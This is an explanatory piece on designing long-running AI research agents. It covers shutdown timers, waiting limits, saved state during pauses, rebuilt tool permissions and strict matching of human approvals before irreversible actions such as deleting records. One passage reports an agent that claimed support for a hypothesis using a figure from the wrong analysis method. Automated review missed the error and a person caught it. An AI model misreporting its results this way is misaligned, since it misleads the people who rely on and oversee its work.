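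An agent needs both a shutdown timer, which limits how long it can go on acting, and a waiting limit, which determines when it gives up on a question. Without a waiting limit, it could spend all its permitted time on one unanswered question. With a waiting limit that let it proceed but no shutdown timer, it could work for days after anyone last checked on it. The scope, which the user and the model agree on beforehand, is also a good place to settle what silence will mean.

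### Saving the work before waiting

*Research-Native by Construction* describes a research agent whose projects run for tens of hours, while a person is present for only a few minutes every few hours. A one-minute limit would almost always expire before that person answered. The designers instead made long waits easier.

Before the software announces any wait without a time limit, it saves the conversation and a copy of the agent's workspace. If the computer restarts overnight, neither the question nor the work it refers to is lost.

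Circumstances may also change during a long wait. When the agent resumes, the software rebuilds the agent's instructions and list of permitted tools so that the current rules apply. It also gives each question an identifier calculated from the decision and the available choices. If the choices change, the identifier changes too, and the software rejects any answer to the old version. In the database example, an engineer's approval on Friday to delete one list of records would not authorize the agent to delete a different list on Monday.

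The software accepts an answer only if it clearly matches one of the choices. Otherwise it stays paused, because asking again does less harm than misreading an answer about something irreversible. When one agent has started another and both are paused, the user answers the inner agent's question first, since the outer agent is waiting for its result.

This design makes waiting less harmful because saved work doesn't disappear. It doesn't prevent losses outside the computer, such as a missed submission date, so a project with a deadline still needs a fallback.

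The designers describe two completed projects. One took 50 hours, and its investigator gave at least 23 numbered instructions. The other ran overnight with nobody present, using almost nine hours of computing. In the first complete draft from the overnight run, the agent claimed support for a hypothesis by reporting a figure from the wrong method of analysis. Four rounds of automated review missed the error, but a person caught it, and the agent reversed its conclusion. The late correction was still useful because nobody had yet acted on the draft.

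These projects show the software can complete long tasks, but the designers report no benchmark and present the projects as illustrations. They don't report how long individual questions waited, how many answers arrived after a restart or how much time the projects lost while the agent was paused. With those figures, they could test whether waiting without a limit was better than a deadline of a few hours followed by a reversible fallback.
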